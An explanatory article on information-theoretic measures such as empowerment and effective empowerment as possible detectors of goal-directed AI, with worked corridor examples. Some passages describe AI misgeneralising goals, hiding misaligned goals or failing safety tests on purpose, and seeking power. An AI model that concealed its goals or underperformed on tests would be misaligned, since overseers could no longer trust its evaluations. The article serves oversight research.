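# Information-theoretic measures of autonomy and empowerment as detectors of agentic AI

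## What the measures are meant to detect, and the information theory they use

Information-theoretic measures of agency quantify, usually in bits, how much a system acts on its own behalf. Researchers in artificial life, neuroscience, physics and machine learning have proposed a range of them over the past twenty-five years or so. Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions could influence what it later senses. Transfer entropy measures how much one process helps to predict another, and self-determination measures capture how well a system's present state predicts its next one. Integrated information concerns how much the parts of a system constrain one another. Causal path entropy measures how many futures are open to a system, and maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some goal.

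Most inventors of these measures wanted to describe living things, or to give robots and simulated creatures something to do when they had no assigned task. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) surveys several such proposals as attempts to make precise the informal idea of an agent as an autonomous system that acts on its environment to fulfil its goals. A newer hope is that one of these measures, computed on a trained AI model, would rise when the model begins to pursue goals. It could then serve as a detector, meaning a measure with a threshold, a baseline for comparison and known rates of false alarms and misses.

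### Four things that "agentic" runs together

There is no settled definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even leading AI companies disagree. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own processes and tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest and loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is convenient here because it leaves open whether the system has any goals. It covers both a thermostat and a language model agent, which is a language model running in a loop in which it reads observations and issues actions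 or calls to software tools.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide agency into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) had earlier listed underspecification (how little the operator must spell out), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Both lists serve governance well. For detection, a slightly different list works better, one that separates capability from the other properties, because capability is what a careless test of goals is most likely to detect by mistake.

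In these measures, autonomy is the degree to which the system, and not its surroundings, determines its states or actions. Writers on policy use the word more narrowly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user. One of its examples is an agent that can only call a calculator but does so all day in the background, unsupervised. This agent has high autonomy and very little power to act. An unsupervised program whose every click depends on the web page in front of it is highly autonomous by the policy definition but hardly autonomous by the information-theoretic one, which counts the web page as surroundings.

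A system's influence on the world is the difference that its actions make, or could make, to what happens around it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this efficacy and stress that it depends partly on the setting. The same model has far more efficacy with a brokerage account than without one. In a footnote, they suggest measuring efficacy with empowerment, but they do not suggest using empowerment to measure goals.

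Capability is how well a system can bring about the outcomes that someone asks of it. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains the system's behaviour. The two are easy to confuse, because the usual evidence for both is success. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, pulled them apart with toy building blocks. In one task a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring action whose readings were off by about 10%, and it could measure as often as it liked. The experimenters first tested separately how accurately each model could estimate a block's height. From that they worked out the tower it would build if it used its skill fully, and then scored

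GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-skill result − random result).

If towers averaged 15 cm with random building, 18 cm with full use of the model's skill and 16.5 cm in practice, the score would be 0.5. A model with little skill still scores 1 if it uses all the skill it has. Most of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Performance alone therefore doesn't show whether a system lacks an ability or has it but doesn't fully use it.

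However, "result" in the formula means the result on the task the experimenters set, so the formula measures how hard a model works towards a goal that somebody has already specified.

### Looking for a goal nobody has named

The concern with a trained model is that it may have a goal nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend, and that researchers cannot yet reliably train systems to behave as intended. Two goals may also require the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. Training may then produce an agent that keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and checking the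 agent in the training situations would not reveal it.

The stock example of misgeneralisation is a simple agent that learned to collect keys and open chests, then kept collecting keys in new levels at the expense of the chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake, and that no known case of misgeneralisation comes near the degree that arguments for catastrophe require. The second point is fair, but the first concerns capability, and a model that can explain a mistake may not be disposed to avoid it.

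In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B walk through a text-based grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, placing a key on one of them lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. This is a mild pull, nothing like a hidden plan. The moves alone do not show whether the key had become a goal or the model had formed a habit from a great deal of text in which keys matter.

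A system might also conceal its goals. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever that helped it. Asking the system about its goals would then be of little use, so it would help to have a measure that needs no candidate goal as input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction. The paper separates which goal a system pursues from the extent to which it pursues one. A developer with a good answer to the second question would know where to start looking, even without knowing the goal.

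### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

All the measures rest on a few quantities that go back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) gives the examples of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads, which has 0 bits. A choice among three equally likely actions has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

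Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A sensor that reports a fair coin flip and errs one time in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip, so it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about it. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which variable drives the other.

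Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. If X and Y are two independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, I(X;Y) is 0 bits but I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, because anyone who knows Z can work out Y from X. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) uses the parity form of this example. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) explains that conditioning can also lower mutual information, when Z repeats what X and Y already share. If X, Y and Z are all copies of one fair coin flip, conditioning on Z lowers the mutual information between X and Y from 1 bit to 0.

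Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between an input and an output over all ways of choosing the input: C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y). It depends on the channel and not on the inputs actually sent. The faulty sensor has a capacity of 0.53 bits, which it reaches when the inputs are fair coin flips. If the input is heads nine times in ten, only 0.21 bits get across, and if it is always heads, nothing does, but the capacity is still 0.53 bits.

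### The loop of sensing and acting, and two ways to study it

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an agent and its world as a loop in discrete time steps with four variables: the state of the environment, the sensor reading, the agent's memory and its action. At each step, the environment determines the sensor reading. The reading and the memory together determine the action, or the probability of each action. The action and the current state of the environment then determine the next state, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each situation. A separate rule, which belongs to the world, determines what follows from an action.

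An investigator can watch this loop or intervene in it. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) distinguishes how much knowing the state of a source helps to predict a destination from how much changing the source would alter the destination. The second question calls for an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside to see what follows. The standard notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is p(y | do(x)), in contrast to the ordinary conditional probability p(y | x). In a causal model, each variable has its own factor, which gives its probability given its direct causes. To compute the effect of do(x), one removes the factor for X, fixes X at x and leaves every other factor unchanged.

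Predictive information and causal effect can differ a great deal. Lizier and Prokopenko studied a row of two-state cells that all update by one fixed rule, which depends on each cell and its two neighbours. On average, knowing the left-hand neighbour's state added 0.08 bits to what a cell's own past already predicted, whereas the causal effect of setting that neighbour was 0.52 bits. Much of the row falls into a repeating pattern, where a cell's past is enough to predict its next state. Observing the neighbour there adds little information, even though changing its state would change what comes next. An observer who does not intervene can therefore miss the causes that maintain a regular pattern.

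Records without interventions are sometimes enough. Salge and colleagues accept them when one can rule out both a common cause of x and y and any influence of y on x. If there is a common cause U that the investigator can observe, averaging over it gives the causal distribution, p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, u) p(u), provided the records contain every relevant combination of x and u, which they often do not.

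### The corridor world

Scores can be compared by hand in a small example. Five cells, numbered 1 to 5, form a corridor. The agent senses its cell number and can move left, stay or move right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is, as in the mazes of Salge and colleagues and the grids of Arghal and colleagues. Four controllers operate the agent, one at a time.

- The random walker picks each of the three actions with equal odds at every step.
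- The script player starts in cell 1 and repeats right, right, left, left by an internal clock. It paces 1, 2, 3, 2 and back to 1, and never looks at its sensor.
- The fixed-goal seeker always moves toward cell 3 and stays there.
- The varying-goal seeker draws a goal cell at random, with equal odds, at the start of each episode (each fresh run), walks to it and stays.

Every controller except the script player starts each episode in a random cell. The only controllers with memory are the script player, which stores its clock, and the varying-goal seeker, which stores its current goal.

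The mutual information between the cell an agent senses and its next action depends heavily on whether it is measured by watching the agent or by intervening. The middle column below gives the values obtained by watching once the seekers have reached their goals. For the last column, an experimenter moves the agent to a random cell at an arbitrary moment and records its next action.

| Controller | Bits, watching only | Bits, intervening on the cell |
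|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 0 | 0 |
| Script player | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fixed-goal seeker | 0 | 1.52 |
| Varying-goal seeker | 0 | 0.38 |

To the observer, the script player is the only one of the four that seems to respond to its position. It always goes right from cell 1 and left from cell 3, and its next action is uncertain only in cell 2. Position and action match because the clock drives both. The records alone are not enough to correct for the clock, because the script player is in cell 1 only at the first tick of its cycle, so they contain no example of what it would do there at the third. An intervention shows that its actions follow the clock rather than its position. If the script player is placed in cell 5 at the start of its cycle, it pushes against the wall twice, moves back to cell 3 and then paces between 3 and 5. The fixed-goal seeker, placed in the same cell, walks to cell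 3 and stops.

The varying-goal seeker is as purposeful as the fixed-goal seeker, but it scores a quarter as much (0.38 bits compared with 1.52) because its choices look partly random to an experimenter who does not know the episode's goal. If the experimenter knows the goal, the score rises to 1.14 bits. A high score would not prove purpose either, because a lookup table that assigned actions to cells arbitrarily, in the same proportions as the fixed-goal seeker, would also score 1.52 bits.

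### Five questions for every measure

1. Does it depend on the policy, or only on the world? The four controllers share the same cells, walls and actions. A measure that uses only the world's rule must give all four the same score in the same cell, whatever they do there. Empowerment in its standard form is of this kind: Salge and colleagues compute it on the assumption that the agent is free to choose any action, whatever its actual policy. Such a number may describe influence very well, but it cannot tell a seeker from a random walker.

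2. Does it separate purpose from noise and from routine? The random walker stands for noise and the script player for routine. Psychologists, whose work Everitt and colleagues draw on, call behaviour habitual when it is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, and goal-directed when the outcome guides the choice. The distinction is hard to keep hold of in practice. One of Everitt and colleagues' own secondary tests counted how many times a model measured a block before giving its answer, as a sign of persistence, and they concede that a model stuck in a loop of repeated output would look just as persistent.

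3. Can anyone compute it with realistic access to a model? An outside tester may have only records of what the model read and did. Some testers can also rerun it in altered surroundings, which allows interventions of the corridor kind. Developers, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, can go further and overwrite its internal activity. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output encodes the next step of a programming task. At the indentation, three tokens before the model began to write that step, a probe could describe it correctly in over 90% of cases. Transplanted from there into a program in another language, the same output triggered the same operation about 87% of the time. This is much stronger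 evidence than behaviour gives. Still, the prompts listed the steps in advance, so the experimenters were looking for goals they had supplied themselves.

4. Does it survive a change of description? One can describe the corridor cell by cell, or lump cells 1 and 2 together as "left" and cells 4 and 5 as "right". The entropy of the random walker's position over a long run is 2.32 bits in the first description and 1.52 in the second, although the walker has done nothing different. One can likewise count the script player's clock as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings. A shift in the numbers does no harm if every controller shifts alike; a shift that reverses their order ruins the measure as a detector. Whether agency itself depends on the observer is a matter of dispute.

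5. Has anyone tested it as a classifier? A demonstration falls well short of this. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, report that empowerment tells apart low, intermediate and high degrees of agency in a simulated agent that must choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze. They produced the three degrees themselves, by altering the agent's internal model of the maze, so the result shows that the number responds to those alterations. A classifier test would take many systems whose status is known on other grounds, fix a threshold beforehand and count the errors of both kinds. Finding those other grounds is the hard part. Most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as Lassiter and Bent observe, and a measure tuned to agree with them could turn out to be one more test of capability.

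## Empowerment as the capacity to influence what is sensed later

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* to address what an animal or a robot should do when nobody has given it a task. They noticed that board game players value mobility, the number of moves open to them, and that people who do not know what to do can sensibly gather money, status and control in the meantime. They wanted a single utility function that would capture this for any body in any surroundings, and summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

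Their measure treats actions as messages that the agent sends, through the world, to its own sensor. The agent starts from a known situation, performs a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and then reads its sensor, S. The rule of the world fixes the probability p(s | aⁿ) of each reading after each sequence. The n-step empowerment of the starting situation is the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S), where S is the reading n steps later.

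If an agent has a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can reliably bring about either of two readings, its empowerment is 1 bit. In a world without chance, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can bring about in n steps.

Empowerment depends on both what the agent can change and what its sensor reports. On an endless grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits wherever it stands. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could bring about many more combinations of the two positions. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, empowerment stayed at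 5.93 bits, even though the agent could still push the box. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), describes empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism". Whoever does the calculation decides what is visible. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit, with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

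### Why a maximum, and how to find it

Computing mutual information requires a probability distribution over actions, which an agent's body and surroundings do not supply. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) considers two natural choices: giving every action sequence equal probability, or finding the distribution that maximises the information. Equal probabilities are misleading when many actions have the same effect. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Equal probabilities give about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no choice. The maximising distribution gives the last action half the probability and yields 1 bit, which correctly reflects two options. Long sequences make the problem worse. In a small world with a trap, Jung and colleagues found that equal probabilities reduced the effective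 number of options in one state from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, because a growing share of the sequences ended in the trap. With the maximising distribution, the number stayed at 2.

Klyubin and colleagues also regard capacity as a measure of what actions cause because, unlike mutual information, it assumes complete control over the input.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from 1972, is the standard way to find the maximum. It runs as follows for an agent in cell 1 of the corridor, looking one step ahead.

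1. Give left, stay and right equal odds of 1/3. The agent then ends up in cell 1 with probability 2/3, since left only pushes against the wall, and in cell 2 with probability 1/3.
2. Score each action by how distinctive its results are, which is the average of log₂ [p(result | action) / p(result)]. Left and stay score 0.58 bits each and right scores 1.58.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Left and stay fall to 1/4 each and right rises to 1/2.
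4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average score stops rising. This average is the mutual information. It was 0.92 bits under equal odds and is now 1 bit, and since all three actions score the same, nothing changes any more.

One update was enough because the corridor has no randomness. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) prove in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that one update is enough in every deterministic world. The final probability of a sequence is inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same place, so an agent that followed the distribution would end in each reachable place equally often. When outcomes are partly random, the algorithm usually needs more updates.

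### The corridor's scores

| Empowerment in bits | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Two steps | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Four steps | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

In the three middle cells, each action has a different result, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. At the ends, two of the three actions have the same result, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. From cell 3, the agent can be in any of the five cells after two steps, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With four steps, it can reach any cell from any other, so all five cells have the same empowerment.

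The table has no rows for the four controllers because standard empowerment does not depend on the policy. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) explain in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* that computing empowerment involves disconnecting the agent's sensor from its actions and feeding in action sequences from outside. This removes the controller from the calculation, and the agent never carries out the sequences. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a person who shares a world with a robot. It calls the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state" rather than a model of what the person will do.

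This nearly rules out classical empowerment as a detector of agentic AI. Suppose a developer computed it for a language model agent at regular intervals during training. As long as the agent kept the same tools, permissions and inputs, the value would stay the same, even if the model acquired a goal. It would not rise with the model's skill either, because the agent's actions are texts and the maximum is taken over every text that the interface accepts, including programs that the model could not write. A new tool or password would change the value immediately. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable measure of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment.

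One way to try to account for the policy is to average empowerment over the cells each controller visits. The table below shows these averages for the long run, after the seekers have reached their goals.

| Controller | Average one-step empowerment | Average two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Script player | 1.44 | 1.98 |
| Fixed-goal seeker | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| Varying-goal seeker | 1.35 | 1.90 |

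The fixed-goal seeker scores highest only because its goal is in the middle. If its goal were cell 1, it would score 1 and 1.58 bits, the lowest of all. The varying-goal seeker ties with the random walker because both spend equal time in every cell, and the script player scores higher than both, though it pursues no goal. The average depends on where a system spends its time and how much room it has to move there.

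A more modest use of empowerment is to treat a nonzero value as a minimum requirement for agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach, attributing agency to a system if it has at least two feasible policies that make a difference to the future outside it. The paper warns against mistaking motion for control, and checks its method on a system that moves but has only one available action. Empowerment was 0 bits for horizons of one, two and three steps, because a channel with a single possible input carries no information. The requirement rules out a drifting leaf, but all four corridor controllers meet it.

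### Continuous and noisy worlds

Much of the technical work on empowerment since 2005 has gone into computing it for environments like those robots face, where states are continuous, numerous or unpredictable. Each extension introduces a choice or an approximation that affects the score.

When states are continuous, the average in step 2 of Blahut–Arimoto becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues estimate from random samples (200 per action sequence in their experiments). They also had to add artificial noise to their simulated machines. Without noise, any two actions lead to at least slightly different states, so every action counts as a separate option and empowerment is always at its maximum. Too much noise makes the effects of different actions hard to tell apart. The right amount depends on the horizon and the length of a time step, and they found it by trial and error for each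 machine.

*C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to make reinforcement learning safer for mobile robots, shows that in a deterministic system, changing the size of the arbitrary noise shifts every state's score by the same amount. The best state therefore stays the best, which is enough for a controller. But a detector needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the noise, since halving the noise in the paper's one-dimensional case adds one bit to every score.

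Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, found a way to compute empowerment without listing action sequences at all, provided that the actions are weak. Near the path that the system would follow if left alone, small pushes have roughly proportional effects, and a matrix records how strongly each later state responds to each earlier push. The channel then splits into separate directions, with capacity (in natural units, where 1 bit is 0.69)

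C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ).

Here ρᵢ is the sensitivity of direction i, and σᵢ is the share of a fixed energy budget that goes into it. A procedure called water-filling divides the budget, favouring the most sensitive directions. Empowerment is therefore high wherever a small push now makes a large difference later. This is true of a pendulum balanced upright, because a slight push determines which way it falls. The formula depends on the pendulum's physics and the strength of its motor, but not on the controller's goal.

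Mohamed and Rezende dealt with large numbers of states. The cost of Blahut–Arimoto rises exponentially with the horizon, and if the agent sees images, the number of possible states is astronomical. They instead train a neural network to guess which actions the agent took from the situations before and after. If q is the network's guess, then

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(a | s, s′),

with equality when the guesses are as good as they can be. In the corridor, nobody who knows only that the agent began and ended in cell 1 can tell whether it stayed put or pushed against the wall, and this ambiguity is exactly what lowers empowerment there. On simulated rooms with up to 400 states, estimates made from pixels correlated almost perfectly with exact values. But the method yields a lower bound, so a low estimate can mean either that the agent has little influence or that the network guesses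 badly. On an unfamiliar system, where no exact value is available, there is no easy way to tell which.

Noise in the world causes a different problem because classical empowerment is open-loop, meaning that it considers only action sequences fixed in advance. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge in gusty wind. Almost any fixed sequence ends in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops on the bridge, and a robot guided by it stays on the near side. A robot that sensed where it was stepping could correct for each gust. Their "process empowerment" therefore takes the maximum over policies that respond to what the agent senses along the way. It rises steadily across the bridge towards the open ground on the far side, and it equals open-loop empowerment in a world without noise.

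A drawback of process empowerment is that its score includes the effects of noise, as the paper that introduced it points out. It measures how well the actions and intermediate observations together predict the final state. Suppose a wind blows the corridor agent one cell left or right at random from cell 3, whatever it does. Two-step process empowerment is then 0.5 bits, even though the agent has no control, because the cell reached after one gust helps predict the cell reached after two. Open-loop empowerment correctly gives 0. The paper mentions a variant that leaves the observations out of the score, but doesn't develop it because the published version is easier to compute. That choice may be reasonable for steering a robot, but a detector built on the published version would raise a false alarm for the leaf.

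### Grading agency in a T-maze

The T-maze of Wilson and colleagues has cheese at the end of one arm and a shock at the end of the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters either arm, it cannot leave, and it keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

At the start, going left and going right are each equally likely to lead to cheese or shock. Because their predicted results are identical, they count as one action. Going to the cue counts as a second, so the agent has an empowerment of 1 bit. In a trap, it has 0 bits. After visiting the cue, it can predict a different result for each of its three actions, which gives 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues label these values intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

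The same agent can receive all three grades, and one move can take it from the middle grade to either of the others. Moving to the cue changes only what the agent knows. An observer who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the outset. The study demonstrates its main hypothesis, that learning and control are linked, because an agent that resolves its uncertainty can reliably bring about more outcomes. But the grades describe a situation and the agent's knowledge of it, and it is odd to say that an agent loses its agency by reaching the cheese.

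Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose anything and so ignores its purpose, from actual empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. They acknowledge that an agent that loves cheese would always score 0 on actual empowerment, because it will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese. The measure therefore gives the most single-minded agent the lowest possible score. The corridor's fixed-goal seeker would also score 0 on effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows.

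The grades also depend on how the maze is described. In the standard version supplied with pymdp, a software library for such simulations, observations have three parts (position, reward and context) and 24 possible combinations. Every action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has moved, and there is no intermediate grade. The experimenters therefore built a simpler maze. They suggest computing empowerment only over the observations about which the agent has preferences. This is sensible when the investigator wrote the agent's preferences, but with a trained model, the investigator would have to know those preferences beforehand.

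The study is a weak test of a detector, because the three values follow by arithmetic from beliefs that the experimenters set by hand. The result therefore relabels a model whose structure was already known. The paper still matches types of governance to the scores, with physical constraints for systems at 0 bits and social or normative influence for those with the highest scores. The scores are a weak basis for choosing governance, since an agent's score changes when it turns a corner.

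### Something to train for

Most researchers who use empowerment use it as a reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that "empowerment maximisation" is a slightly odd phrase, since capacity is already a maximum. In practice, it says, the phrase covers both training a policy to come close to the capacity of the state it is in and training it to visit states where the capacity is high. In the corridor, a policy that achieves the first with a one-step horizon picks each action with equal probability in the three middle cells, as the random walker does. A policy that pursues the second with a two-step horizon walks to cell 3 and stays there, as the fixed-goal seeker does.

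Agents that act to increase their empowerment behave in ways that look strikingly purposeful. Jung and colleagues' simulated pendulum swung itself up and balanced without being rewarded for it. When it had to learn the physics as it went, it reached steady performance in 3 episodes, compared with 23 to 165 for a standard algorithm rewarded for balancing, though it then scored somewhat worse on that reward. Mohamed and Rezende's agent built a wall to keep lava out of its corridor. Jung and colleagues call such behaviour "seemingly goal-driven" and explain that in tasks that amount to staying alive, the states with the most options are the ones a designer would have chosen as goals. They add that this match fails if the task is to hold the pendulum at a slant, because an empowerment maximiser would still go for the upright position. A controller that held the pendulum at a slant would be just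 as purposeful but have less empowerment.

More recent work trains agents to increase someone else's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trained coding assistants to complete only the predictable part of what a programmer was about to write and to stop where a real decision began. A language model estimated how predictable each continuation was, and the assistant learned to supply the longest one that stayed above a threshold. In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, which averaged about 208 per person, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's 333. The method measures predictability, which only sets an upper limit on how much the programmer's next word could influence the rest of the program, but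 it seems to have worked well enough.

Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeker. High empowerment alone doesn't show that a system seeks power, because the score is the same whether the system sought its many options, its task happened to lie where they were, or its owner gave it administrator rights. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to move the system to a place with fewer options, change what its task required, and see whether it still went back to where it had more. Even then, the experiment could detect only a preference for having options. It would miss a system whose goal was to reach cell 1, because that system would give up options to get there.

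## Estimating empowerment from the records of language model agents

Classical empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead use the actions the agent actually takes, so the result depends on the agent's policy. They call this quantity effective empowerment, and used it to train AI assistants to increase a person's influence over a shared world without guessing the person's goals. They could sample the person's behavior, but not everything the person might have done.

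*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the idea to language models with an algorithm, EELMA, that estimates an agent's effective empowerment from records of what it read and did. Song's project page, *EELMA*, presents the work as a response to the danger that language model agents will seek power, but the paper mostly presents the score as a measure of capability that requires no benchmark tasks.

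The definition runs as follows. An agent in state s takes an action a, and some steps later it is in state s*. The number of steps is random: one step has probability 1 − γ, and each further step is γ times as likely as the one before. With γ = 0.9, the average is ten steps. The effective empowerment of s is

E(s) = I(A; S* | S = s) = average of log₂ [p(s* | s, a) / p(s* | s)],

where the actions and later states come from the agent's own behaviour. The agent's overall score is the average over the states it visits.

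Effective empowerment counts the information an action carries about a later state, whether the action brings that state about or reveals something about the agent, such as its goal, that will bring the state about later.

### What the four controllers score

One step ahead from cell 3, the random walker looks slightly more influential than the varying-goal seeker. The walker scores 1.585 bits, the cell's full classical empowerment. The seeker, starting an episode in cell 3, goes left if its goal is cell 1 or 2, right if it is cell 4 or 5, and otherwise stays. These moves have probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so the seeker scores 1.522 bits.

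The scores differ two steps ahead. After a first move to the left, the walker is equally likely to end up in cell 1, 2 or 3, and after a first move to the right, in cell 3, 4 or 5. These ranges overlap, so the first move only weakly predicts the final cell. Knowing the first action reduces the uncertainty about that cell from 2.197 bits to 1.585 bits, which gives the walker a score of 0.612 bits. The seeker never turns back, so its first move still predicts which side of the corridor it will end up on, and its score stays at 1.522 bits.

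| Effective empowerment in bits | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Random horizon, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker, from cell 3 | 1.585 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Varying-goal seeker, from cell 3 | 1.522 | 1.522 | 1.522 | 1.522 |
| Fixed-goal seeker, any cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script player, average over its cycle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The choice of horizon therefore determines whether the measure separates steering from noise. The script player spends half its time in cell 2, where its next move may be left or right, so its score averages 0.5 bits one step ahead. Two steps later it is back in cell 2 either way. With the random horizon its score falls almost to zero, so in this example the measure also separates steering from routine.

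The fixed-goal seeker's cell determines its action, so the action carries no information and the seeker scores 0 at every horizon. The measure cannot detect a single-minded agent unless the agent's goals vary. If training gave a model one overriding aim that it pursued the same way every time, the model's effective empowerment would fall.

The varying-goal seeker's records give a high score, 1.522 bits, because its goal drives both its first move and its later ones. The first move itself has much less influence. Suppose an experimenter forces that move, choosing left, stay or right with the seeker's usual frequencies but without regard to its goal. The seeker then corrects its course, so the forced move carries 0.52 bits about its position two steps later, less than the walker's 0.612, and none from the fourth step on, by which time the seeker has reached its goal whichever move was forced.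 The high score is still useful for a detector, which should pick up a persistent hidden goal, but if the recorded state includes the goal, this seeker's score also drops to 0. In one of Song and colleagues' test games, the text that the agent reads at every step lists the goal, so the score could depend heavily on which part of that text counts as the state.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* isolates the goal with a measure called "goal revelation", the mutual information between an agent's goal and the path it takes. Goal revelation is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for the varying-goal seeker in cell 3 and 0 for the random walker, as it is for any policy that ignores the goal. The paper proves that goal revelation can never exceed the information that flows from the agent's actions to its path, though it can be far lower, since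 a large flow may concern things unrelated to any goal. Computing goal revelation requires a list of candidate goals, which an investigator of a trained model lacks.

### How EELMA computes the score

In the corridor, one can count how often each action leads to each cell. Counting works poorly for a language model agent, because it may never read the same page twice and differently worded texts can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues therefore train neural networks to estimate the ratio inside the logarithm.

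1. Collect hundreds of runs and draw triples from them, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and a state that the same run reached a random number of steps later. All three are texts.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers with a pretrained embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, and compress each list to 32 numbers with a small trainable network.
3. Pass the present through one encoder and the later state through another. Multiplying the two outputs together gives a matching score, which should be high when the later state is a likely sequel to the present.
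4. Train the encoders on a multiple-choice task. Given a present, they must pick out its true sequel from a batch of 256 candidates, most of them taken from other runs. They do this once with the state alone and once with the state and the action.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the difference over the records.

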